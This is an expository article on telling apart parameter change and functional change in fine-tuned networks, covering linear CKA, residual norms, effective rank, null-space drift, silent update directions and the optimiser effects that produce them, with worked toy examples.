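# Comparing functional change with parameter change in fine-tuning: CKA, residual norms and the effective rank of the update

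## Weights, activations and three meanings of a changed function

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset, usually on a smaller dataset aimed at one task or style of behaviour. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows how much the weights in each part of the network changed, but not how much the computation changed. A layer's outputs can stay nearly the same after a large change to its weights, or become quite different when its weights have barely changed.

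Researchers use three kinds of measurement to tell such cases apart. Linear CKA gives the similarity of two sets of activations, residual norms show how far a layer's output has moved, and the effective rank of the update estimates how many directions the weight change uses. Because these quantities differ, treating one as another can easily lead to a wrong conclusion about what fine-tuning did.

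### Linear layers and their activations

Most of the weights in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector x of n numbers and returns a vector y = Wx of m numbers, where W is the layer's m × n weight matrix. Each number in y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with the weights given by the corresponding row of W.

A transformer stacks many blocks, each with two parts. The attention part uses linear layers (the query, key, value and output projections) to move information between positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies its input h by a matrix W₁, applies a non-linear function φ to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂, which gives W₂φ(W₁h). Both parts add their output to a running vector through a skip connection instead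 of replacing the vector. The input to a late layer is therefore a sum of contributions from everything before it, and a change near the start of the network can affect every later layer.

Activations are the vectors a network computes internally as it processes an input. To compare two models, researchers run both on the same fixed set of inputs, called the probe set, and record the activations at the same place in each. For each model, the N recorded vectors, one per input, form the rows of an activation matrix X, which has one column per dimension. If X holds the inputs to a linear layer with weight matrix W, the layer's outputs are XWᵀ. For example, *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 290 fixed inputs and compares activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to its last layer.

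Every number from such a comparison is specific to its probe set. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models may agree on a set of inputs merely because those inputs are easy, and then disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### The update, its directions and its size

For a single layer, the update is the new weight matrix minus the old one, ΔW = W′ − W. Ordinary ("full") fine-tuning can change every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product serves as the update. The new weights are W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with r = 8 trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million.

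The product BA is a sum of r pieces, b₁a₁ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ. Each piece takes the component of the input along aᵢ and adds a proportional amount of bᵢ to the output. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such pieces that sum to it, so BA has rank at most r. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and that in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it did so even with r = 1, a single piece per weight matrix.

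An update from full fine-tuning does not come as a ready-made list of pieces, but the singular value decomposition produces one for any matrix. It writes

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ, the singular value. The input directions are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the strongest term comes first.

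The effect of each term in the singular value decomposition of ΔW depends on both its singular value and the inputs the layer receives. For example, the update ΔW with rows (0, 2) and (0.5, 0) has singular values 2 and 0.5. The stronger term doubles the second input coordinate and adds the result to the first output coordinate. The weaker term halves the first input coordinate and adds the result to the second output coordinate. For the input (3, 1), the layer's output changes by (2, 1.5). The weaker term contributes three-quarters as much as the stronger one because this input lies mostly along the weaker term's input direction.

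The Frobenius norm ignores the inputs and gives the overall size of a matrix: square every entry, add the squares, take the square root. Squaring and adding the singular values gives the same answer, here √4.25, or about 2.06. Dividing the norm of the update by the norm of the original weights gives the relative weight change,

ρ = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F,

the plain measure of parameter change. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, apply it to models for satellite imagery and weather. When the weather model Aurora adapted to forecasts at the resolution of its pretraining, ρ was about 0.06, and at a finer resolution it was about 0.22. In one satellite model, CROMA, ρ went above 1.3 on a crop-classification task, so the update was larger than the weights it modified.

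The weights of language models often change much less. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) computed the same ratio over whole models instead of single layers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changed the weights by about 15% of their norm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed them by 0.01% to 0.1%.

ΔW is usually the difference between two stored files, so it omits any change lost when the weights were rounded for storage. In three of the DPO updates that Shiromani examined, rounding to the 16-bit format had erased the change in 67% to 79% of the weights. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a 120-billion-parameter model. Both changed by roughly 0.003% of their weight norm, yet their benchmark gains differed. In the 16-bit version, 43% of the squared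 change was in the shared experts, MLP components that process every token. In the 4-bit version, those components did not change at all because rounding erased such small updates. The paper attributes the difference in gains to which weights each format allows to change. That fits the figures, though a comparison of two models leaves room for other explanations.

Other work also suggests that the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Shiromani used an approximation for small changes to compare how far each update and random weight changes of equal size shifted the model's next-token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning had about five times the effect of a random change, and DPO had between about 400 and 23,000 times the effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained small subsets of LoRA parameters in Qwen2.5 models, some chosen by a score and others at random. The random subsets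 moved about as far as those chosen by score, but the models' predictions hardly changed.

These results cast doubt on some common inferences from weight changes. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) found relative weight changes below 0.02 in the early blocks of a model of orbital motion and above 0.10 in the deep ones, and took this as evidence that fine-tuning was overwriting the model's high-level knowledge of physics. The weight figures alone show only that the deep blocks changed more.

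### What "the layer's function has changed" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and a network can satisfy one of them without the others.

**The layer's own map has changed.** This is tested by feeding the same input vectors to the old and new weights and comparing the outputs. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) defines the "fine-tuning effect" of an MLP block as its new output minus its old output for the same input h. For a single linear layer, the difference is ΔWx. It can be zero even when ΔW is large, as in null-space drift. *KUDA* (2026), a paper on making language models forget, proves that an update acting only on input directions absent from a layer's data leaves the layer's output on that data unchanged.

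**The layer's output has changed inside the running model.** Each model now runs in full on the same text, so the new layer receives x′, the output of the modified layers before it, and the comparison is between Wx and W′x′. These can differ even if this layer's own weights are unchanged. In *Not How Many, But Which*, for example, most of the parameters selected for training were in the lower layers, but the change in predictions, measured layer by layer, was largest in the later ones.

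**The model's final outputs have changed.** For a classifier, these are the predicted classes or their probabilities, and for a language model, the next-token probabilities or the generated text. Klabunde and colleagues reserve the word "functional" for comparisons of outputs and call comparisons of internal activations "representational". Other researchers use "functional" more loosely.

The same edit can change a function in some of the three senses but not others. Suppose two consecutive linear layers have nothing between them, and we multiply the earlier layer's weights by an invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the later layer's weights to cancel it. Both weight matrices are now different, and each layer gives different outputs when tested alone on its old inputs. In the running model, the earlier layer's output also changes, but the later layer's output stays the same because its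 new weights exactly cancel the change in its inputs. The model's final outputs are therefore unchanged.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' final outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final classification layer. However, models with the same outputs may have quite different activations. The researchers conclude that one generally cannot expect scores of output similarity and activation similarity to correlate.

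The measurements match up with the claims as follows.

| Claim | What the test compares | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own map has changed | Wx with W′x, on identical input vectors | Fixed-input residual |
| The layer's output has changed in the running model | Wx with W′x′, each model running in full | In-network residual; linear CKA |
| The model's final outputs have changed | Predictions or behaviour | None of the three |

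Each of the two residuals is the norm of a difference divided by the size of the old output. Linear CKA usually compares the activation matrices of the two running models, and its score, from 0 to 1, doesn't change when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. The table has no row for the effective rank of ΔW because it is calculated without inputs. Effective rank measures roughly how many directions the update is spread across, while relative weight change measures the update's size. Relating effective rank to the change in the layer's own map also requires the inputs.

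Some methods don't fit into a single row. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) passes the activations of intermediate layers through the model's output head, the last step that turns a vector into token probabilities. The result indicates how easily the task's answer can be recovered at that depth. The paper separates this "output-mediated" quantity from change in the geometry of the activations, which it measures with CKA. It finds the largest changes in geometry in about the last tenth of the layers. Neither measurement shows whether those late layers changed their own maps or passed on changes from earlier layers.

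### An early statement of the puzzle

Takagi (2022) ran into this problem in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* and wrote a short appendix about it. Takagi fine-tuned three transformers to control simulated robots using recorded trajectories, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. The three were GPT-2, pretrained on text, iGPT, pretrained on images, and a transformer with random initial weights. Takagi used 100 samples to compute linear CKA between each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, and also measured how far the weights had moved.

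The CKA and weight-change results seemed to conflict. In both pretrained models the weights barely changed, but CKA was low at nearly every layer, which suggested large changes in the activations. The randomly initialised model had larger weight changes and higher CKA.

Takagi argued that this was not a contradiction, for three reasons. First, a layer's activations depend on all the weights before it as well as its own, and the shallow layers of the pretrained models had moved relatively far. Second, some weight changes do not affect the output. If a unit's input is negative and its non-linearity returns zero for negative numbers, its weights can change without effect as long as the input stays negative. Third, CKA treats certain different activation matrices as identical.

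Idle weights and the invariances of CKA can explain why the score stays high after large weight changes, as in the randomly initialised model, but not why it is low in a layer whose weights hardly moved. Of the reasons given, only the dependence on earlier layers can explain the low scores in the pretrained models. On this explanation, the layers' outputs changed in the running model, while their own maps may have changed little. Giving the old and new versions of each layer the same inputs would test this, but Takagi did not run that test.

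The change may also come from the input layers. The robot's states, actions and target rewards enter the transformer through small linear layers that neither GPT-2 nor iGPT had in pretraining, so these layers presumably started from random values and were trained during fine-tuning. Takagi's weight comparison covered only the transformer blocks, not these input layers. If the input layers changed a lot, the inputs to every block changed too, and CKA could fall throughout the network even if the blocks themselves changed very little.

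GPT-2 and iGPT both had low CKA and small weight changes, but their final outputs led to very different results on the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward. GPT-2 reached a normalised score of 79.5, and iGPT reached 2.6.

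## How a weight update becomes a change in a layer's output

For a fixed input x, changing a linear layer's weights by ΔW changes its output by ΔWx, so only the part of ΔW that acts on directions present in the inputs affects the output. Projecting ΔW onto the span of the inputs isolates that part.

### The active part and null-space drift

Take the vectors x₁, …, x_N that the layer receives on the probe set. Their weighted sums form the used subspace, whose dimension we call r. Let P be the projector onto it, the matrix that keeps the component of a vector inside the used subspace and removes the rest. Any update then splits in two:

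ΔW = ΔW·P + ΔW·(I − P)

For every probe input x, Px = x and (I − P)x = 0. The null-space drift, ΔW(I − P), therefore has no effect on the probe set, and the whole change in output comes from the active part, ΔWP. The squared norms of the two parts add up to the squared norm of ΔW, so null-space drift can be reported as a fraction of the update's squared norm.

The projector comes from the activation matrix X, which has the inputs as rows. The input directions v₁, …, vᵣ with non-zero singular values in the singular value decomposition of X span the used subspace, and P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vᵣvᵣᵀ. With a large probe set, working with XᵀX takes less computation because it has only n rows and columns. *Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proves that this finds the same unused directions. If XᵀXv = 0, then vᵀXᵀXv = ‖Xv‖² = 0, so no input has any component along v.

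The used subspace cannot have more dimensions than there are input vectors. With 290 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, at least 3,806 dimensions are unused, and a random update would have about 93% of its squared norm in the null part. A large null share can therefore be due to a small probe set rather than to fine-tuning.

Real activations rarely leave a direction completely empty, so researchers choose a cutoff below which they treat a direction as empty. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted fine-tuned models to keep refusing harmful requests. They collected the inputs to an MLP's second matrix on harmful prompts that the original model refused, and computed the eigenvectors of the matrix corresponding to XᵀX. They then restricted updates to the eigenvectors with very small eigenvalues, so that outputs on those prompts would hardly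 change. *KUDA* uses a similar projection to protect the knowledge a model should keep, but loosens the cutoff because that knowledge is entangled with the knowledge it aims to remove.

An update can have a large effect along an input direction with a small eigenvalue if the update is large in that direction. If v is a unit eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ, the update along v adds λ‖ΔWv‖² to the squared output change, summed over the probe set. With λ = 0.0001 and ‖ΔWv‖ = 100, the contribution is 1, the same as with λ = 1 and ‖ΔWv‖ = 1. A cutoff based only on the inputs can therefore label part of the update as null-space drift even though that part changes the output.

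### A layer with four inputs

A small example shows how much weight change and output change can differ. Let W be the 4 × 4 identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged, and let the probe inputs be (±2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, ±1, 0, 0). The used subspace is spanned by the first two coordinate axes. The Frobenius norm of W is 2.

Consider four updates:

| Update | What it does | ‖ΔW‖_F² | Relative weight change | Null-space share of ‖ΔW‖_F² | New outputs for (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) |
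|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 3 to the third and fourth diagonal entries | 18 | 2.12 | 100% | (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | Turns the first two coordinates by 90 degrees | 4 | 1.00 | 0% | (0, 2, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| C | Deletes the second coordinate | 1 | 0.50 | 0% | (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| D | Combines A and C | 19 | 2.18 | 18/19, or about 95% | (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) |

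Update A is more than four times as large as C but changes none of the outputs, and this would still be true if the 3 in A were replaced with 3,000. C erases one of the two coordinates in which the inputs differ. D has the same effect as C on the probe set, although its relative weight change is also more than four times as large as C's.

That holds only for these inputs. If the layer later received (0, 0, 1, 0), update A would quadruple its output.

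### When earlier layers change too

Fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once, and the input to a given layer moves from x to x + Δx. Multiplying out the new output and subtracting the old one gives

W′x′ − Wx = W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx

The same formula applies to a whole probe set. If each column of X is one input, the layer's output changes by W·ΔX + ΔW·X + ΔW·ΔX. The first term is the old weights applied to the change in the inputs, which comes from earlier layers. The second is this layer's update applied to the old inputs, and the third is the update applied to the change in the inputs. The in-network residual includes all three terms, while the fixed-input residual includes only the second.

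Null-space drift can appear only in the third term. The first does not contain ΔW, and in the second the null part cancels.

Suppose the toy layer has received update A, and a change in an earlier layer turns its input from (2, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0.5, 0). The old weights alone would change the third coordinate of the output by 0.5. Update A adds another 1.5, so the output moves by 2, four times as far as it would have without the null-space drift.

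Peng and colleagues derive the same three terms for a layer followed by a non-linearity, whose slope multiplies each term. They then drop the third term because it is a product of two changes, which is reasonable when both changes are small. However, this removes the only term through which null-space drift can act, and the outputs on the probe set do not limit how large that drift becomes.

They argue from the two remaining terms that a defence must constrain both weights and activations. They are right that if it constrains only the activations on a set of reference prompts, changes to the weights can still alter the output on other prompts. Their claim that constraining only the weights leaves W·Δx free needs a qualification, because for a fixed prompt, a layer's input changes only if weights earlier in the network change.

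If the network's inputs stay the same and every layer's update consists purely of null-space drift, no activation on the probe set changes. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, prove this one layer at a time. The first layer receives its old inputs, on which its update has no effect, so it returns its old outputs. The second layer then also receives its old inputs, and so on to the end. The result holds for updates of any size and for any non-linearity that acts on each number separately. A constraint on weights alone can therefore fail only if it is approximate, it leaves some weights free, or the network receives inputs outside the set used to define it, all of which are likely in practice.

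Pandey proposes detecting when null-space drift could become active by measuring the share of the new activations' squared norm that lies outside the span of the old activations, ‖X′(I − P)‖_F² / ‖X′‖_F². For the changed input (2, 0, 0.5, 0), this is 0.25/4.25, or about 6%. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. The score also leaves out ΔW, so it shows whether null-space drift could affect the output, but not by how much.

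### Changes that never reach the final output

An update can change a layer's output without changing the network's final output. Lanzillotta and Hofmann count all the ways this can happen when only one layer changes.

For probe input i, let Dᵢ be the matrix that converts a small change in the layer's output into a change in the final output. It can differ between inputs because the later non-linearities have different slopes on different inputs. With those slopes held fixed, the update changes the final output by DᵢΔWxᵢ. The update is silent if this is zero for every probe input. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, the number of independent silent directions is

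m(n − r) + r(m − q) + (rq − rank J)

Here q is the number of independent output directions that affect the final output on at least one probe input. J is the coefficient matrix of all the equations DᵢΔWxᵢ = 0, and its rank is the number of independent constraints they impose on ΔW. A bias counts as one more input coordinate that always equals 1.

The first term counts "feature-null" directions, the directions available to null-space drift. The second counts "downstream-null" directions, in which the layer's output changes but nothing later depends on it. The third counts "co-occurrence" directions, which exist because an input direction and an output direction may both matter, but never on the same input.

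Suppose the rest of the network after the toy layer is linear and depends only on the first coordinate. Update C then has no effect on the final output, even though it is entirely active within its own layer. There are 4 × 2 = 8 feature-null directions and 2 × 3 = 6 downstream-null ones. A linear network has no co-occurrence directions because Dᵢ is the same for every input, so 14 of the 16 directions are silent. Only the first two entries in the top row of ΔW affect the final output, and update B changes both.

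Lanzillotta and Hofmann illustrate co-occurrence with a 2 × 2 matrix and two inputs. The final output depends only on the layer's first output for the input (0, 1), and only on its second output for (1, 1). Every input direction and every output direction matters for at least one input, so the first two terms of the count are zero. Yet the final output imposes only two constraints on the four weights. For example, the top-left weight can take any value, because it multiplies zero on the first input and affects only the layer's first output on the second, where that output has no influence.

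ReLU, a non-linearity that returns zero for negative numbers, creates many such cases because a unit's incoming weights matter only on the inputs for which the unit is active. This is a general form of Takagi's point about idle weights. Unlike null-space drift, a change to an inactive unit's incoming weights can alter the output if it is large enough to switch the unit on.

### How much room silent changes have

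Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured these spaces in small networks trained to recognise MNIST handwritten digits, and they repeated the training three times. The main network had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and its second and third layers had 16,512 parameters each. The probe set was 10,000 training images.

They took measurements when the training error first fell to 0.1% and again when the network fitted its training data almost exactly. In the second and third layers, feature-null directions made up 0–7% of the parameter dimensions, while all silent single-layer directions together made up 16–64%. A test for null-space drift alone would therefore miss most of the changes that leave these networks' final outputs unchanged.

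Training for 500 passes through the data raised the third layer's feature-null share to 33–41% and its total to 89–93%. In the second layer, the feature-null share stayed at zero, but the total rose to 58–66%.

Most of the feature-null directions in the third layer come from second-layer units that are off for all 10,000 images. The third layer always receives a zero from such a unit, so the 128 weights attached to that input can change without affecting the layer's output on these images. After 500 passes, one of the networks had 42 such units, which account for all 42 × 128 = 5,376 of its feature-null directions. The other two networks had slightly more directions than this calculation gives.

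Co-occurrence accounted for 76–91% of the silent directions in the second layer at the two earlier stages, and for 32–64% in the third. Nearly all of these came from units active on only some of the images.

These figures measure how much room a layer has for silent changes. How much of that room a real update uses also depends on the training data and the optimiser. The room varies widely with architecture. After 500 passes, silent directions made up 6.7% of the second layer in a network 32 units wide and 87.9% in one 256 units wide. At a width of 128, increasing the number of hidden layers from two to five reduced the share from 79.9% to zero.

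Adding inputs to the probe set can only remove silent directions, but in the 128-unit networks, doubling the set with new digit images preserved 93.8–99.0% of those in the hidden layers. Adding images of pure noise also left most of them in place. This suggests that, at least in these networks, the silent directions did not arise only from the choice of images.

Two updates that each leave the network's final output unchanged can change it when combined. Suppose the rest of the network depends only on the toy layer's first output, and an update to an earlier layer makes it write to the toy layer's third input coordinate, which used to be zero. If W is unchanged, the final output doesn't change. Now suppose a second update changes W so that the third input coordinate is added to the first output. Alone, this update also has no effect, because the third coordinate is still zero. Together, the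 two updates change the final output through the term ΔW·Δx.

In MNIST networks with 64 units per layer, the single-layer silent spaces could be combined freely after training on all 60,000 images. The result was different after training on 1,000 images. The single-layer spaces then had 13,034 dimensions in total, but the researchers' two constructions produced jointly silent spaces with only 6,719 and 7,999 dimensions.

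Much less is certain for transformers. Lanzillotta and Hofmann fine-tuned a vision transformer on satellite images and examined the first matrix of its last MLP, which has 2,362,368 parameters including biases. They constructed an exactly silent space of only 3,072 dimensions. This space exists because the preceding normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean, which leaves one direction unused for every input.

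Counting constraints gives a far larger number of silent directions. With 10,000 images and 45 outputs, there are at most 450,000 constraints, so at least 1,912,368 directions have no effect on the outputs to first order. Many of them may affect the outputs after a larger step. The transformer's non-linearity, GELU, is smooth and has no exactly flat region. The MNIST networks with GELU showed no clearly exact silent space within a layer, only a large approximate one.

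### Symmetries

Some silent changes involve two layers that compensate for each other, as with the invertible matrix M in the earlier two-layer example. Two other changes of this kind remain silent even with a non-linearity between the layers.

Reordering the units of an MLP's hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can change the weights a lot without changing the MLP's output. If the rows of the first matrix are perpendicular to one another and every row moves to a new position, the relative change in that matrix is √2, or about 1.41. Fine-tuning starts from the original order, so it is unlikely to reorder most of the units. Permutation is a greater concern when comparing networks trained separately.

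The second is rescaling. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The equivalent weights lie along a curve, not a straight line. Increasing the incoming weights and bias by 50% and reducing the outgoing weights by 50% therefore changes the unit's contribution to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value.

Rescaling does not work for an ordinary MLP with GELU, and when Lanzillotta and Hofmann tried it there, the outputs changed substantially. But many current language models use a gated MLP, which *KUDA* writes as

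W_down[Swish(W_gate h) ⊗ (W_up h)]

where ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Since W_up h does not pass through the non-linearity Swish, multiplying a row of W_up by any non-zero number and dividing the matching column of W_down by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

### Two meanings of "null space"

So far, "null" has referred to directions missing from the layer's inputs. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, use the term for directions missing from the original weights. They write W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain as many output and input directions as the smaller dimension of W, and define

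ΔW_null = ΔW − UUᵀ·ΔW·VVᵀ

If W has more inputs than outputs, ΔW_null acts on input directions outside the span of V. If W has more outputs than inputs, ΔW_null changes the output in directions outside the span of U. If W is square, U and V cover every direction, so ΔW_null is always zero.

Neither quantity can substitute for the other. The toy layer is square, so ΔW_null is zero for all four updates, including A, which consists entirely of null-space drift. The opposite happens in a layer with W = (1, 0) and inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The update (0, 1) belongs entirely to ΔW_null because the second entry of W is zero, but it changes the outputs by 1 and −1 because both inputs have a non-zero second coordinate. Such inputs are plausible in a transformer, where the running vector also carries information for other layers.

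In the language models that Qi and colleagues studied, ΔW_null typically held 26–56% of the update's squared norm. They attribute this share mainly to the shapes of the matrices, and a noise baseline, the value for random matrices of the same shapes, supports this. For OLMo 2 7B, the baseline is about 27% and the measured shares were 26–27% across three stages of training. For Llama 3 8B, the baseline is about 52% and the measured shares were 50% and 51%. The size of ΔW_null is therefore a poor indicator of what these models learned.

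ΔW_null can matter a great deal to a model's performance. Qi and colleagues added only ΔW_null to the original weights and averaged the models' scores on five mathematics benchmarks. MiMo-7B scored 9.6 before supervised fine-tuning, 65.6 after it, and 44.7 with ΔW_null alone. Qwen3-8B scored 21.2, 60.4 and 9.7, so ΔW_null alone made it worse than the original model. If ΔW_null had been null-space drift on the benchmark inputs, both models would have kept their original scores.

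## Where null-space drift comes from and how large it is

Null-space drift does not change a layer's output on the probe set. Plain gradient descent produces none if the probe set covers the layer's training inputs. In practice, fine-tuning can produce drift because it uses other optimisers, often applies weight decay, and may train on inputs that the probe set lacks.

### The gradient is a sum of outer products

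For an input x, let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, also called the error. The weight in row i and column j multiplies xⱼ and adds the result to output i, so the gradient for that weight is δᵢxⱼ. Together these entries form the outer product δxᵀ. For a batch of N inputs, the gradient is the sum

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δ_N x_Nᵀ

Every row of G is a weighted sum of the inputs. If a unit vector v is perpendicular to every input, then Gv = δ₁(x₁·v) + … + δ_N(x_N·v) = 0. Gradient descent only subtracts multiples of such matrices from W, so ΔWv stays zero however long training lasts. Momentum, which averages past gradients, doesn't change this, as *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* (2017) points out.

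The same argument gives a bound for a direction v along which the inputs have little energy. Let λ = ‖Xv‖² be that energy, and let D be the matrix whose rows are the errors. Then ‖Gv‖ ≤ ‖D‖_F √λ, so a direction with 1/10,000 of the energy has 1/100 of the bound.

In *ZO-Act*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly real gradients concentrate on the strongest input directions. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three epochs on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and examined the query projections of three layers. At the end of training, the input direction that had been strongest beforehand accounted for a clear portion of the gradient's squared norm, and the top 32 accounted for more. Their training method restricts each layer's update to its strongest input direction and estimates gradients without backpropagation. It reached 87.0% on RTE, against 92.0%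 for full fine-tuning, so one direction per layer was enough for most of the performance on this task.

### Adam's rescaling

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second (*Adam*, 2014). On the first step, each average contains only one gradient, so the ratio is 1 or −1 and every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount.

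Suppose a layer has one output and receives the input (2, 1) with an error of 1. The gradient is (2, 1), but Adam's first step lies along (1, 1). The squared length of (1, 1) is 2, of which 3²/5 = 1.8 lies along the input. The other 0.2, or 10%, is perpendicular to the input. If the layer receives only this input, every later gradient is also a multiple of (2, 1), and every later step lies along (1, 1). Null-space drift therefore makes up 10% of the finished update's squared norm.

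The share can be much higher for inputs with more entries. If the entries resemble draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, about 36% of the first step's squared length is perpendicular to the input. If one entry out of 100 equals 100 and the rest equal 1, the share is 96%. Transformers produce such outliers, known as massive activations, and *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) tries to explain them.

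Adam causes no drift in a null space that lines up with the coordinate axes. If an input coordinate is always zero, every gradient in the matching column of W is zero, so Adam doesn't change that column. Units that are off for every input, as in Lanzillotta and Hofmann's digit networks, create such a null space. Rotating the inputs would make drift possible in the same null space. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) makes the general point that rotating a feedforward network's data also rotates its parameter space, and that adaptive optimisers are sensitive to such rotations.

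The first step is probably the worst case when inputs vary. After many steps, the average squared gradient for a weight is roughly the typical squared error of its output times the typical squared size of its input coordinate. Dividing a whole row of the update by one number keeps that row in the span of the inputs, so differences in error size between outputs cause no drift. *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* uses one scaling factor per row for this reason. The remaining drift comes from differences in typical size between input coordinates, and is small if those sizes are similar.

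For linear regression with more weights than data points, *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) gives a condition under which the drift stops. Suppose the part of the rescaling that acts outside the span of the data shrinks as 1/t^α after t steps, and the weights inside the span converge as 1/t^β. If α + β exceeds 1, the weights outside the span settle at a fixed value. In language-model fine-tuning, random batches keep the gradients noisy, so it is often the falling learning rate that ends the drift.

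### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. The gradient can counteract this shrinkage in used directions but not in unused ones. With a constant learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one millionth, so 10,000 steps remove about 1% of W's component in the null space.

One per cent is a large change for fine-tuning. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on yes/no questions and found mean relative weight changes below 1.1% in every parameter group. But many runs are much shorter than 10,000 steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, fine-tuned models for two passes over 111,657 mathematics examples in batches of 512, or about 436 steps. At their learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by at most about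 0.04%. If the weights are held only in a 16-bit format, rounding can erase steps this small.

Drift from weight decay is easy to recognise because it is a scaled copy of the original weights. If decay is the only cause, ΔW(I − P) equals −c·W(I − P) for some small c. If the null part of the update is not a multiple of W(I − P), it must have another cause.

### LoRA's random starting point

LoRA can produce null-space drift even with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. The gradient for A is γBᵀG, whose rows lie in the span of the inputs, so training never changes the part of A outside that span. If A₀ is the starting matrix, the null part of the update is

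ΔW(I − P) = γBA₀(I − P)

This is zero at the start but generally becomes nonzero once B changes. LoRA freezes W, so weight decay acts on A and B instead and gradually shrinks this random component.

*Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) tracked the share of the inputs' energy that lies in the subspace spanned by A's rows during LoRA training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The share rose above its starting value in most groups of layers but fell below it in one MLP down-projection. The equations would predict the rise, because the part of A inside the span of the inputs can grow while the random part outside stays the same.

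### Inputs missing from the probe set

Some apparent null-space drift may be change that fine-tuning was meant to produce. Suppose the four-input toy layer trains only on (0, 0, 1, 0), while the probe inputs use only the first two coordinates. Gradient descent then changes only the third column of W. The null-space share is 100%, even though the entire update serves the training task. Adding the training input to the probe set would reduce the share to zero.

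Inputs to a layer also change during training. Each gradient step lies in the span of the layer's current inputs, some of which the original model may never have produced. Part of the update can therefore look null on the old inputs but still change the layer's output through the term ΔW·Δx. Dong and colleagues found that the inputs changed little in their three query projections. The strongest input direction was almost the same after fine-tuning as before, and the top 32 directions overlapped slightly less. A larger dataset or a more unfamiliar task could shift the inputs further.

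The choice of inputs matters just as much when looking for parameter changes that don't affect the final output. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses ½ΔθᵀFΔθ to approximate how far a small parameter change Δθ shifts a model's predictions on reference prompts, where F is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts. A direction that has no effect under this approximation for one set of prompts may matter for another. Estimating F from N samples also gives a matrix of rank at most N, so in a model with billions of parameters almost every direction appears to have no effect.

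### Drift in the logits

The last layer of a language model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe movement in this direction as null-space drift. Unlike input-side drift, it changes the layer's output, and in Lanzillotta and Hofmann's terms it is downstream-null.

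The gradient with respect to the logits equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Its entries sum to zero, so it has no component that would raise or lower the average logit. Chen and colleagues argue that optimiser noise can therefore make the average drift, and that weight decay can determine the direction.

One method trains a model on a mixture of its own logits and those of a weaker, earlier checkpoint. Measured on 200 examples, Qwen3-4B's average logit fell from 2.87 to 0.97 after this training, while the norm of the logits after subtracting their average fell by only 0.8%. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, the uniform shift alone has a norm of about 740, or 40% of the norm of the old logits. It would appear as a large change in a comparison of raw logits, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Training did change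 the predictions, though, and the largest logit rose from 48.75 to 60.50.

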